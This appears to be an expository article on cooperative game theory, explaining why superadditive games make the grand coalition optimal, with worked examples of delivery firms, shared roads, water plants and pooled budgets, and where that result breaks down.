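# Superadditive games: why the grand coalition is optimal, and how far that holds in practice

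## Players, coalitions and the best way to divide into groups

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of decision makers can earn when they can make binding agreements. Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *Coalitional games with transferable utility*, describe its basic model, in which any set of players can form a group and sign an agreement that earns them a certain profit. Such a game is superadditive if any two separate groups can earn at least as much together as apart. In a superadditive game, no division of the players into groups earns more in total than a single group containing everybody.

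According to a classical argument, that result holds for almost all games, because a merged group can always keep doing what its parts did before. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues report this argument in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* but dispute it, arguing that many games are not superadditive because forming a group has its own costs.

### Three firms, seven coalitions

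Suppose three delivery firms, A, B and C, work in the same city. Each has its own customers and trucks, and many of the trucks leave the depot half empty. If two firms share trucks, one truck can serve a street that used to need two. In *Cooperative game theory approach to allocating benefits of horizontal cooperation* (2013), Lozano, Moreno and colleagues attribute these savings to economies of scale, including larger vehicles and more power to negotiate cheap rates. Delivery is a common example in this field. Sandholm and Lesser ran the experiments in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents* (1997) on real vehicle-routing data from five dispatch centres. *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) still opens with delivery companies that share their deliveries.

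The firms are the players, or "agents", as computer scientists usually call them. A coalition is any non-empty set of players who act together, and a firm working alone counts as a coalition of one. Three players can therefore form seven coalitions. The grand coalition, written N, contains every player. The table gives illustrative figures for each coalition, in thousands of dollars a week.

| Coalition | Revenue | Cost | Value |
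|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| {B} | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| {C} | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| {A, B} | 70 | 48 | 22 |
| {A, C} | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| {B, C} | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| {A, B, C} | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Each firm keeps its contracts whichever coalition it joins, so revenues add up and only costs change. A and B spend a total of 52 when they work separately and 48 when they share trucks, so the pair earns 22 instead of 18. The last column is the characteristic function v, which gives each coalition S its value v(S). For example, v({A, B}) = 22. By convention, the empty set has value 0.

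Calculating each entry requires solving a planning problem. To get the 48, for example, someone has to work out good routes for the combined fleet of A and B. Sandholm and colleagues treat this work as a separate activity from choosing the groups and sharing the money. The basic model takes the resulting values as given.

A characteristic function also assumes that a coalition's value depends only on its members. Firm A, for example, earns 10 whether B and C run one fleet or two. That would be false if B and C could undercut A's prices after joining. In *Computational Coalition Formation*, Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings give markets as the typical case where the assumption fails, since what a group can charge depends on the competition it faces. Such cases need a richer model.

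A further assumption is transferable utility: a coalition's value is a single sum that its members can divide as they like. This holds whenever payoffs come in a universal currency, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham note in *Coalitional Game Theory*, so it is harmless for firms that deal in dollars. It fails in Elkind and colleagues' example of researchers who write a paper together, each of whom gets credit towards promotion at a different university and cannot give any of it to a co-author. In their numerical example, two players must choose between a plan that pays them 5 and 1 and a plan that pays them 2 and 7. Without transfers they disagree, and neither plan is obviously better for the pair. With transfers they can pick the second plan, worth 9 in total, and have the second player pay the first 4. They end up with 6 and 3, so both do better than under the first plan. Ranking groupings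 by a single total makes sense only because such payments are possible.

The values in the table should be treated with some caution because they depend on what the analyst assumes, such as whether A's drivers may load at B's depot or whether a joint fleet has to keep all three dispatch offices open. Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, stress that there is no canonical way to make these choices. They study players who pool budgets to pay for indivisible projects, such as towns that fund infrastructure together. The game is superadditive when they let a coalition use all of its members' combined capacity, but it may not be when they cap the coalition's use of shared items below that, even though the players and their separate problems are the same.

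### Five ways to divide three firms

A coalition structure is a division of all the players into coalitions, with each player in exactly one. Three firms can form five coalition structures. The value of a structure with coalitions S₁, …, Sₖ is the sum of their values, v(S₁) + … + v(Sₖ).

| Coalition structure | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 10 + 8 + 6 | 24 |
| {A, B}, {C} | 22 + 6 | 28 |
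| {A, C}, {B} | 18 + 8 | 26 |
| {B, C}, {A} | 15 + 10 | 25 |
| {A, B, C} | 30 | 30 |

The grand coalition has the largest total, 30. A structure with the largest possible total is an *optimal coalition structure*, and computer scientists call the task of finding such a structure *coalition structure generation*. Some authors instead look for the smallest total cost, as Guajardo and Rönnqvist (2015) do in *Operations research models for coalition structure in collaborative logistics*. Both approaches give the same answer here because revenue is fixed at 90. The five structures cost 66, 62, 64, 65 and 60, and the grand coalition costs the least.

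Suppose instead that a fleet of three firms needs a full-time coordinator who costs 3 a week, while two firms can manage by telephone. The value of the grand coalition drops to 27, and the best structure is {A, B}, {C}, at 28. A full merger is still worth more than complete separation, 27 to 24, so a manager who compared only those two would approve the merger and lose 1 a week compared with the best structure. Such coordination costs are realistic. In *Optimizing a partnership structure for horizontal collaboration in logistics*, Parsa, Andersson and colleagues (2026) modelled companies that share distribution centres and replenish stock jointly. Their problem was not superadditive, and coordination costs strongly influenced which groups were worth forming.

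More than one structure can be optimal. In another of Elkind and colleagues' examples, three children who care only about ice cream pool their money to buy it. Charlie and Marcie have $8 each and Pattie has $1; a 500-gram pack costs $7, a 750-gram pack $9 and a 1,000-gram pack $11. Together the three can buy 1,250 grams, but Charlie and Marcie can buy the same amount without Pattie. If Pattie joins just one of them, that pair can buy 750 grams and the other child 500, again 1,250 in total. Four of the five possible structures therefore yield 1,250 grams, and the fifth, in which each child buys alone, yields 1,000. Theorists call the grand coalition optimal when no other structure does better, even if some do equally well.

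Three players can form only five coalition structures, few enough to add up the value of each by hand, but ten players can form 115,975. If a game is known to be superadditive, there is no need to search for the best structure, because the grand coalition is always among the best. Sandholm and colleagues therefore call coalition structure generation trivial in such games. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues ran their software on cases with full pooling, they already knew the answer and were timing how fast the software could certify it.

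### What "optimal" leaves open

The largest total settles which structure earns most. It does not settle how the members divide the proceeds, or which structure will form.

Elkind and colleagues define an outcome of a game as a coalition structure together with a list of payments, in which each coalition shares out exactly what it earns. Knowing that the three firms do best together settles the coalition structure but not the payments, so the firms still have to divide 30. Equal shares of 10 would give A exactly what it earns alone, while C, the smallest firm, would gain 4, and A might well call that unfair.

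The best-known alternative is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average amount it adds to the group over every order in which the players could join. A adds 10 if it comes first, 14 if it joins B, 12 if it joins C and 15 if it comes last. Averaged over the six possible orders, this gives A about 12.7, and the same calculation gives B about 10.2 and C about 7.2. Other standards of fairness would give different shares, but the total is 30 under all of them, so the optimality of the grand coalition doesn't help in choosing between them.

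Elkind and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which four parties with 40, 30, 22 and 9 seats decide by simple majority how to spend $1 billion. A coalition is worth the full billion if it can win the vote and nothing otherwise. The parties can group themselves in fifteen ways, and the eleven that contain a winning coalition tie for the largest total. The grand coalition is one of these, but knowing that it is optimal explains almost nothing about the politics, which is all about who gets into the majority and on what terms.

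How players divide the earnings and which coalitions they form also affect each other. If the firms agree on equal shares, A and B receive 20 between them but could earn 22 as a pair, so they have a reason to drop C. Under the Shapley value they receive almost 23 and no longer have that reason. Sandholm and colleagues observe that the coalition a player wants to join depends on the share it would get there. Jackson and colleagues similarly say that the grand coalition often forms, but that this can depend on having chosen the right division. In some games, every division leaves some players with a reason to break away, even though the grand coalition earns the most.

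Theorists have long treated coalition formation as a separate problem. In *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974), Aumann and Dreze picture the players going off to business lunches in separate groups, each negotiating over its own earnings. Their theorems concern how a group should divide its money if it forms. They admit that the picture does not explain why those groups would form. They call a structure "efficient" if it reaches the highest total available, and they allow that players may end up in an inefficient one. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) similarly distinguishes structures that maximise the total from structures that no player has an incentive to leave.

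In *Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra (2013) show how hard it can be to forecast what other players will do, even when agreements are sure to be kept once made. Their example is a market with a handful of sellers who consider forming a cartel. A firm that is invited to join has to guess whether the others, if it refuses, will drop the plan or form a smaller cartel without it, leaving it to face one large rival. The firm cannot work this out from the joint profit of the full cartel.

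The cartel also shows that a structure can be "optimal" for the players while harming others. Taguelmimt and colleagues, like many computer scientists, call the total value of a structure "social welfare", but this total covers only the players. A full cartel charges the monopoly price. If A, B and C used their merger to raise delivery charges as well as to fill their trucks, the value of the grand coalition would rise, but the table would not include their customers' higher bills. To count those losses, an analyst would have to add the customers as players, which would create a different game, possibly with a different best structure.

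## What superadditivity is and why it makes the grand coalition optimal

Adding up all five coalition structures showed that the three delivery firms earn most as a single group. Comparing coalitions two at a time leads to the same answer without any list of structures. A game is superadditive if

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all disjoint coalitions S and T,

where "disjoint" means that S and T have no member in common. For three firms, this comes to six comparisons.

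| Merger | Value apart | Value together |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 18 | 22 |
| A with C | 16 | 18 |
| B with C | 14 | 15 |
| {A, B} with C | 28 | 30 |
| {A, C} with B | 26 | 30 |
| {B, C} with A | 25 | 30 |

The merged coalition earns more in every row, so the game is superadditive. If the three firms need the full-time coordinator, they together earn 27 instead of 30, and {A, B} and C lose 1 by merging. The other five mergers still increase earnings, but the definition allows no exceptions, so the game is no longer superadditive.

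### Why repeated merging never loses value

Start from any coalition structure S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ and merge the first two coalitions. The merged coalition is worth at least v(S₁) + v(S₂), and the remaining coalitions are worth what they were before, so the total does not fall. The structure now has k − 1 coalitions. Merge two of those, and carry on until only the grand coalition is left, which takes k − 1 mergers in all:

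v(S₁) + v(S₂) + v(S₃) + … + v(Sₖ) ≤ v(S₁ ∪ S₂) + v(S₃) + … + v(Sₖ) ≤ … ≤ v(N).

v(N) is at least as large as the total value of any coalition structure, so the grand coalition is optimal. In the three-firm example, merging A and B first raises the total from 24 to 28, while merging B and C first raises it to 25. Either way, bringing in the remaining firm raises the total to 30. This argument requires C's value to stay at 6 when A and B merge. A characteristic function guarantees that, but the proof fails if a merger can help or harm the players outside it.

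Magaña and Carreras (2018), in *Coalition formation and stability*, interpret the inequality in terms of payments. If the players in a superadditive game split into groups and each group demands what it could earn separately, the grand coalition can always afford to meet those demands. This is guaranteed only for one grouping at a time. The firms can pay {A, B} its 22 and C its 6 out of 30, but superadditivity alone does not ensure that one division of the money will satisfy {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} all at once.

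Breaking up a coalition never raises the total in a superadditive game, so no structure earns less than complete separation. For the firms, that lowest total is 24. Superadditivity does not determine how {A, B}, {C} compares with {A, C}, {B}, because mergers alone cannot turn one into the other.

### Ties and strict superadditivity

The definition uses ≥, so a merger may leave the total unchanged. The three children's ice cream game is superadditive, but adding the third child to any pair does not increase the total, which is why four of its five structures tied.

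The grand coalition always ties with another structure if the game has a null player, a player who adds nothing to any coalition. In one of Magaña and Carreras's examples, player 1 earns 1 alone, player 2 earns 3 alone, and the two earn 6 together, while player 3 is null. The grand coalition is worth 6, and so is the structure that keeps player 3 separate. In the extreme case, an additive game, no merger changes the total, so every structure is optimal.

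If > replaces ≥ in the definition, the game is strictly superadditive. Every merger then raises the total, so every other structure is worth less than v(N) and the grand coalition is the only optimum. The delivery game is strictly superadditive, since all six mergers in the table bring a gain. Some papers, including *Coalition Structure Generation on Graphs* (2014), call the ≥ version "weakly superadditive" to stress that merging never lowers the total but may not raise it.

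### Subadditive games, in which players do best alone

Reversing the inequality gives a subadditive game, where v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T) for all disjoint S and T. Merging coalitions never increases their total value, so it is optimal for every player to work alone.

*Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023) defines v as subadditive when −v is superadditive. In a subadditive game, merging the members of any coalition S one at a time shows that −v(S) is at least the sum of −v({i}) over its members, so S earns at most what its members would earn alone. Since this holds for every coalition in a structure, no structure has a higher total value than the one in which every player is alone. The grand coalition has the lowest total, or ties for it.

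When a table lists costs instead of values, the condition that favors merging is subadditivity, not superadditivity. Every merger of the three delivery firms saves money, so their cost function is subadditive. With revenue fixed, subadditive costs and superadditive values are equivalent. A reader who finds "subadditive" in a paper on shared transport should check whether the function measures costs or values.

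Many games are neither superadditive nor subadditive. In the example of the firms with a coordinator, A and B gain 4 by merging but lose 1 when C joins them. *Coalition Structure Generation on Graphs* handles such games by writing each one as the sum of a superadditive game and a subadditive game. For the firms, the superadditive game is the original table of values, and the subadditive game assigns −3 to the grand coalition and 0 to every other coalition.

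### Monotone games

A game is monotone if v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever T contains S, so adding members never lowers a coalition's value. Monotonicity does not imply superadditivity, because a coalition can be worth at least as much as each of its parts but less than their sum.

Suppose every coalition is worth 1, as if any group could claim one grant of the same size, however many members it had. The game is monotone because adding members never lowers a coalition's value. But it is not superadditive, because two separate groups collect 2 in total and only 1 if they merge. With n players, the total is n if everyone stays separate and 1 if they form the grand coalition.

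*Cohesive efficiency in TU-games* (Béal, Casajus and colleagues, 2019) gives a less extreme example. Three players own parts of a transport network, and each coalition ships one unit of a good, worth 8 on arrival, by the cheapest route its members own. Adding members never removes a route, so the game is monotone. Player 1 owns a route that yields a profit of 3, and players 2 and 3 own a separate one that yields 4. They earn 7 in total if they ship separately, but only 6 if all three form one coalition, because the model allows each coalition a single shipment however many routes it has.

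Superadditive games need not be monotone either. Let v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = −1 and v({1, 2}) = 0. The game is superadditive because the pair's value equals the sum of the players' separate values, but it is not monotone because adding player 2 to player 1 lowers the value from 1 to 0. The grand coalition is still optimal because player 2's loss counts towards the total even when the players are separate.

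This mismatch depends on where the zero point of each player's payoff is set. *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) uses the fact that a game stays superadditive after a change of scale or a fixed payment to each player. A bonus to player 2 appears on both sides of every inequality that involves player 2, so it cancels. With a bonus of 2, the three values become 1, 1 and 2, and the game is also monotone. Every superadditive game in which no coalition has a negative value is monotone, because the players who join S to form T are worth at least 0 as a coalition of their own.

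### Convex games

Convexity is a stronger property than superadditivity. A game is convex if

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T,

including those that overlap. When S and T have no members in common, v(S ∩ T) is 0 and the condition reduces to superadditivity, so every convex game is superadditive. An equivalent condition is that the amount a player adds to a coalition never shrinks as the coalition grows. Lloyd Shapley showed in a research memorandum, *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965), that such games have an especially regular set of stable ways to divide the money. His later article, *Cores of convex games* (1971), describes them as games in which the incentive to join a coalition increases with its size.

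Lee and colleagues give a superadditive game that is not convex. Three players have a budget of 2 each, and a project costs 4 and earns 4. No player can afford it alone, any two can, and all three can still afford only one. Single players are worth 0, pairs 4 and the grand coalition 4. Merging coalitions never lowers their total value, but the second member of a coalition adds 4 and the third adds nothing. The convexity condition fails because {1, 2} and {1, 3} are worth 8 in total, while their union and intersection are worth 4 + 0.

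*Cooperative Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, includes a similar game in which three players can get $1 together, any two can get α, and one alone gets nothing. This game is superadditive for every α from 0 to 1, but convex only up to α = ½, because convexity requires that the values of two overlapping pairs add up to no more than $1.

Dehez and Pacini prove that a superadditive game with three players and some gain to share is convex exactly when the two largest pair gains add up to no more than the gain of all three. A group's gain is what it earns beyond the total its members would earn working alone. The delivery firms gain 4, 2 and 1 in pairs and 6 as a trio, so their game is just convex, since 4 + 2 = 6. If the grand coalition were worth 29 instead of 30, the trio's gain would fall to 5, and the game would still be superadditive but no longer convex.

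Dehez and Pacini found that 30% of three-player superadditive games with a non-empty core are convex, if all possible pair values are equally likely. A non-empty core means that at least one division of v(N) leaves no coalition able to earn more on its own. The grand coalition is optimal in a superadditive game even without convexity, which matters more for dividing the proceeds.

### More than the result needs

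Superadditivity guarantees that the grand coalition is optimal, but the grand coalition can be optimal without it. Suppose single players are worth 1, pairs 1.5 and all three players 4. Any two players lose 0.5 by merging, so the game is not superadditive. The grand coalition is still optimal because it earns 4, while three separate players earn 3 and a pair and a single player earn 2.5. The step-by-step proof fails here because the total falls from 3 to 2.5 before it rises to 4. If players merged two coalitions at a time and rejected any merger that lowered their total, they would all stay separate.

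Combining production can also raise costs. Béal and colleagues describe three producers who need to make 1, 2 and 3 units of output. A plant that makes q units costs 0.15q² + 2q + 2. Closing one plant and moving its output to another saves the fixed cost of 2, but each extra unit costs more as the remaining plant's output rises. If the two plants were making a and b units, this adds 0.3ab to the total cost, so the move saves money only if ab is below about 6.7.

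Every pair of producers passes that test, since the products of their outputs are 2, 3 and 6. But once the producers of 1 and 2 units have merged, adding the third would combine 3 units with 3, and their product, 9, is too high. The best structure keeps the third producer separate. It costs 18.7, against 19.4 for a single plant and 20.1 for three separate plants, so the full merger can be a mistake even when every pair of producers would save money by merging.

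A game is called cohesive if the grand coalition is optimal, meaning that v(N) ≥ v(S₁) + … + v(Sₖ) for every coalition structure {S₁, …, Sₖ}. Magaña and Carreras use a stricter definition, which requires v(N) to exceed the total value of every other structure. Many standard methods of dividing the proceeds assume that everyone joins one group, and Manea points out in lecture notes at MIT that such methods have an attractive interpretation only in cohesive games.

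### The superadditive cover and the exact condition

Any game becomes superadditive if each coalition can split into smaller ones whenever that raises its total value. The resulting game is the superadditive cover, v̂, where v̂(S) is the largest total value S can reach by dividing into parts. Keeping S whole counts as one of the options, so v̂(S) is never below v(S).

The cover is always superadditive. The best division of S and the best division of T together form one possible division of S ∪ T, so v̂(S ∪ T) is at least v̂(S) + v̂(T). As Aumann and Dreze note, the cover is also the smallest superadditive game that is nowhere below v. Let w be any other such game. Applying superadditivity repeatedly shows that w(S) is at least the total that w assigns to any division of S, which is at least the total that v assigns to it. Since v̂(S) is the total that v assigns to the best division, w(S)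 is at least v̂(S).

It follows that a game is superadditive exactly when it equals its own cover. The grand coalition needs much less. Since v̂(N) is by definition the total of an optimal coalition structure, the grand coalition is optimal if and only if

v(N) = v̂(N).

The table compares the transport network with the game in which pairs lose by merging.

| Coalition | Network, v | Network, v̂ | Losing pairs, v | Losing pairs, v̂ |
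|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {3} | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Neither game is superadditive, because v and v̂ differ in at least one row for each. In the game with losing pairs, they differ only for the pairs and match in the last row, so the grand coalition is optimal. In the network game, v is 1 less than v̂ in the last row, so the players lose 1 if they act as one group.

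Aumann and Dreze remark that when v̂(N) exceeds v(N), the players lack a major incentive to form the grand coalition. Béal and colleagues argue that in that case fairness requires a planner who divides the proceeds to share out v̂(N), which is 7 in the network, because the players can earn that much by organising themselves better.

### How many inequalities there are to check

To count the inequalities in the definition, place each of the n players in S, in T or in neither. That gives 3ⁿ arrangements. In 2ⁿ of them S is empty and in 2ⁿ of them T is empty, and the one arrangement with both empty appears in both groups. Subtracting the arrangements with an empty coalition leaves 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1. Swapping S and T gives the same inequality, so the number of distinct inequalities is

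(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1)/2.

The same numbers appear in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) entry *Stirling numbers of second kind S(n,3)*, where they count the ways to sort n + 1 labelled balls into three identical boxes with none left empty. The extra ball marks the box for players in neither coalition.

| Players | Coalition values | Inequalities | Coalition structures |
|---|---|---|---|
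| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 28,501 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,742,343,625 | 51,724,158,235,372 |

With three players, comparing the grand coalition directly with every other coalition structure is quicker than checking superadditivity. With ten or more, checking superadditivity takes fewer comparisons. The two checks also overlap. For four players, Magaña and Carreras count 25 superadditivity inequalities, seven of which already compare the grand coalition with a structure of two groups. Only seven other structures then remain to be checked for cohesiveness.

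A computer can easily make 1.7 billion comparisons. Computing the million or so coalition values is often harder, because each one requires solving its own planning problem.

A game's properties can be hard to test even when a short formula gives the value of every coalition. Grabisch and Tiwary (2026), in *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games*, study games in which a coalition's value is a sum of terms, each belonging to a small subset of its members. If no term involves more than three players, a linear program of modest size can test whether the game is convex. If terms may involve four players, the test is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

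A proof can show that a game is superadditive without checking every pair of coalitions. For their game with full pooling, Lee and colleagues suppose that two separate coalitions merge and carry out both of their best plans at once. The combined plan fits within the pooled budget and respects each member's private limits, so the merged coalition earns at least as much as the two did apart.

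## The argument that almost all games are superadditive

Lee and colleagues proved superadditivity by letting two merged coalitions carry out both of their old plans at once. The idea dates from the start of cooperative game theory in 1944, when von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, derived the values of coalitions from a strategic game. A strategic game lists each player's possible plans and the payoffs from every combination of plans. They assumed transferable utility, so a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs.

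Their main case was the zero-sum game, in which some players' gains always equal the others' losses. Chan (2024) recounts in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* that they assumed that when a coalition forms, everyone else forms an opposing coalition. The game then becomes a contest between two sides, and a coalition's value is the most it can be sure of winning. This cautious measure makes sense in a zero-sum game because the opponents gain most by making the coalition lose as much as possible.

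Most economic games are not zero-sum. To cover them, von Neumann and Morgenstern added a fictitious player whose payoff brings the total to zero. This player cannot influence the play but can pay the others to cooperate. According to Chan, the device was never widely used as a tool of analysis, and in 1960 Aumann and Peleg applied the idea of a guaranteed payoff directly to games that are not zero-sum.

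### A coalition's value as a guarantee

A coalition S chooses a joint plan p, and the players outside it choose a joint plan r. Let u(S; p, r) be the total payoff of S's members. The guaranteed value of S is

v(S) = max over p of min over r of u(S; p, r).

The coalition works out the worst that outsiders could do against each of its plans, then picks the plan with the best worst case.

Suppose three neighbours share a damaged road, and each can pay 3 to repair one stretch. Every repaired stretch is worth 2 to each neighbour, whether or not they paid. The worst outsiders can do to a coalition is repair nothing.

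| Coalition | Best plan | Benefit to members | Cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | Repair nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two neighbours | Repair two stretches | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| All three | Repair three stretches | 18 | 9 | 9 |

A single neighbour who repaired a stretch would pay 3 for a benefit of 2. Two neighbours get a joint benefit of 4 from each stretch, so each repair is worth its cost. The game is superadditive, since 0 + 0 is less than 2 and 2 + 0 is less than 9.

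### Why guaranteed values are superadditive

The same holds for the guaranteed values of any strategic game. Let S and T be disjoint coalitions, let p be the plan that guarantees v(S) to S, and let q be the plan that guarantees v(T) to T.

1. The merged coalition S ∪ T adopts p and q together.
2. The remaining players choose some plan r. Everyone outside S is now following either q or r. S's guarantee covers every combination of outside plans, including this one, so S's members earn at least v(S).
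3. For the same reason, T's members earn at least v(T).
4. The merged coalition therefore earns at least v(S) + v(T), whatever r is. Since v(S ∪ T) is the best guarantee available to it, v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

The road game shows how a merged coalition can do better than this minimum. Suppose neighbours 1 and 2 merge with neighbour 3 and all keep to their old plans. The pair repairs two stretches and earns 2, as before. Neighbour 3 repairs nothing and earns 4. Its guaranteed value was 0 because, when it acted alone, the other two might have repaired nothing. The old plans thus yield 6 in total. Merging also makes it worthwhile for neighbour 3 to repair a stretch, which raises the total to 9.

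In *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games*, Gromova, Marova and Gromov (2019) wrote out the proof for games in continuous time, having found no readily available version. They also calculated the values for a game in which countries earn revenue from their own emissions and suffer damage from the total stock of pollution. In this game, outsiders harm a coalition most by emitting as much as their limits allow.

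When coalitions merge, every term but one in the formula for the merged coalition's guaranteed value equals the sum of the separate coalitions' terms. The exception is proportional to sD², where s is the number of members and D is the sum of their damage rates. For two countries with damage rates of 1, sD² totals 1 + 1 = 2 if they act separately and 2 × 2² = 8 if they merge. The merged countries gain because each cuts its emissions to reduce the damage to both.

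### Guarantees are not forecasts

A common objection to guaranteed values is that outsiders rarely act only to do harm. In the pollution game, countries that emitted up to their limits would suffer from the extra pollution themselves. Gromova and colleagues accept that the objection has some merit, and Chan calls guaranteed payoffs overly pessimistic outside zero-sum games.

The road game supports them. If neighbours 1 and 2 form a coalition and neighbour 3 stays out, the guaranteed values add up to 2. But the pair has every reason to repair its two stretches, which would give neighbour 3 a benefit of 4 and bring the total to 6. The grand coalition is still optimal. It has no outsiders to guard against, so its value of 9 is the largest total that any combination of plans can produce, including the plans the neighbours would choose in separate groups.

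A game may no longer be superadditive under more realistic assumptions about outsiders. One such assumption is that outsiders keep to their plans from a Nash equilibrium of the original game, where no player gains by changing plans alone, while the coalition chooses its best plan. Gromova and colleagues report that the resulting coalition values are not superadditive in general.

A small game shows why. Suppose players 1 and 2 can together take 10 from player 3, but neither can do it alone. Player 1 gains 12 from the theft and player 2 loses 2, so player 2 refuses unless the two have agreed to share the proceeds. In equilibrium there is no theft and everyone earns 0. Under the alternative rule, {1, 2} is worth 10 because it can steal, while player 3 is worth 0 because the others are assumed not to. The grand coalition is also worth 0, since theft only moves money between its members. The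 separate values add up to 10 because they count the same money twice, once as stolen and once as still held by player 3. Guaranteed values do not have this problem, because player 3's guaranteed value is −10.

Gromova and colleagues compare four main rules. Two assume that outsiders do as much harm as possible, and both always give superadditive values. The other two assume that outsiders keep to their equilibrium plans, and neither gives superadditive values in every game. Until recently, they note, theorists treated superadditivity as part of the definition of a characteristic function. Theorists now treat it as a property that some characteristic functions lack.

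### Every superadditive game comes from some strategic game

Chan proves a converse, that every superadditive characteristic function can be produced by some strategic game. In Chan's construction, each coalition acts as a single player that maximises its members' total payoff. A coalition's value is what it earns in a Nash equilibrium between coalitions, rather than the payoff it can guarantee itself.

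For two players who are worth 0 each alone and 2 together, the construction gives the following game, with player 1's payoff listed first.

| | Player 2 acts separately | Player 2 acts jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 acts separately | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Player 1 acts jointly | −2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without an agreement, each player does better by acting separately whatever the other does, so both earn 0. As a coalition, they choose by their total payoff, which is 2 if they act jointly and 0 otherwise. For larger games, Chan gives each player one plan for every coalition the player could join and sets the payoffs so that each coalition does best with the plan designed for it.

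Chan's games are constructed to produce a given characteristic function, and nothing suggests that real situations resemble them. But the theorem shows that superadditivity is the only condition a characteristic function must satisfy to come from a strategic game in this way. It also gives theorists some reason to regard superadditive games as the natural subject of the field.

### The informal version

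Computer scientists know the argument in another form, which Sandholm and colleagues reported in 1998. A merged coalition can, at worst, keep using the solutions of its parts. This form doesn't involve strategic games or guarantees.

*Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai, 2007) gives the example of three municipalities, E, W and S, that need water purification plants. Costs are in millions of dollars.

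| Municipalities | Cost of separate plants | Cost of a joint plant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and W | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| E and S | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| W and S | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| All three | 100 | 80 | 20 |

W and S save nothing by sharing a plant. If their joint plant cost 90 instead of 80, they could still agree to build two plants and pay 80, so their saving as a coalition would still be 0, not −10. The classical argument explains only why no merger has to lose money. It does not explain why all three save 20, which depends on the cost of large plants.

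Many theorists assume superadditivity. Kalai does so in the general part of the survey, and can therefore discuss how to divide the grand coalition's earnings without asking which coalitions would form. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, say that the search for the best coalition structure had received little attention because of this focus on superadditive games.

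### An exact modern case: pooling budgets

In the budget-pooling game of Lee and colleagues, players can differ in which items they can use, how much of each they may take and how much profit they make from it. Players may also have private constraints, which stay the same when a coalition pools its budgets. The coalition's value is the highest profit that any permitted plan can earn. Finding it means solving an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

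Suppose coalition S has a budget of 7 and its best plan costs 6 and earns 9, while coalition T has a budget of 5 and its best plan costs 4 and earns 6. If they merge and every member takes the same items as before, the combined plan has to pass four tests:

- It must fit the pooled budget. It costs 10, and the budget is 12. In general, two plans that each fit their own budget also fit the sum of the two budgets.
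- It must respect the members' private constraints. It does, because no member has changed what it does.
- It must stay within the limit on each shared item. Full pooling sets this limit at the sum of the members' own limits, and members who each stay within their own limits cannot exceed that sum.
- It must use whole units. When two coalitions merge, an item that only one member of each could use becomes a shared item, and the model then requires its total to be a whole number. The total is the sum of two whole numbers, so it passes.

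The combined plan is therefore permitted and earns 9 + 6 = 15. The merged coalition's best plan earns at least as much, so the game is superadditive. It may earn more, because S and T each had 1 left over, and the combined 2 may be enough for a project that neither could carry out alone.

The proof relies only on the fact that each coalition has a best plan and that the merged coalition can carry out these plans side by side, so it holds even though finding a best plan is NP-hard.

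### Four premises

Whether it concerns roads, water plants or budgets, the classical argument depends on four premises:

1. Every earlier combination of plans stays open to the merged group.
2. Coordinating the members and choosing a plan cost nothing.
3. Members carry out the plan as they would have done apart.
4. The way outsiders group themselves does not change what the group earns.

Delivery firms A and B earn 10 and 8 a week when they work separately. After a merger they can still run their old routes (premise 1), their drivers work as well as before (premise 3), and firm C's choice of partners does not affect the merged firm's earnings (premise 4), so the old routes still bring in 18. The firms pay nothing to arrange the merger or plan its routes (premise 2), so they keep the whole 18, plus any savings from sharing trucks.

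Each premise can fail. A competition authority might forbid the merged firm from serving some streets, or planning a larger fleet might take more staff. Drivers might take less care once they share the profits with strangers. Firm C might join a rival and undercut the merged firm's prices. Aumann and Dreze call superadditivity "intuitively rather compelling", but add that acting together may be difficult, costly or illegal.

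Lee and colleagues' model satisfies all four premises by construction. The old plans remain available after full pooling, and the model deducts nothing for the work of finding the best plan. It treats members' decisions as numbers in a program, so members cannot be careless. Coalitions never compete for the same resources, so a coalition earns the same however the other players are grouped.

In the strategic version, the fourth premise holds because a coalition's value is what it can guarantee itself whatever outsiders do. The other three still depend on assumptions about the agreement. Chan describes cooperative games as games in which players can sign binding agreements at no cost, enforced by an outside authority such as a court. The second premise holds if signing is free, and the third holds if the court can enforce every detail of a plan. The first holds because a coalition can choose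 any combination of its members' individual plans.

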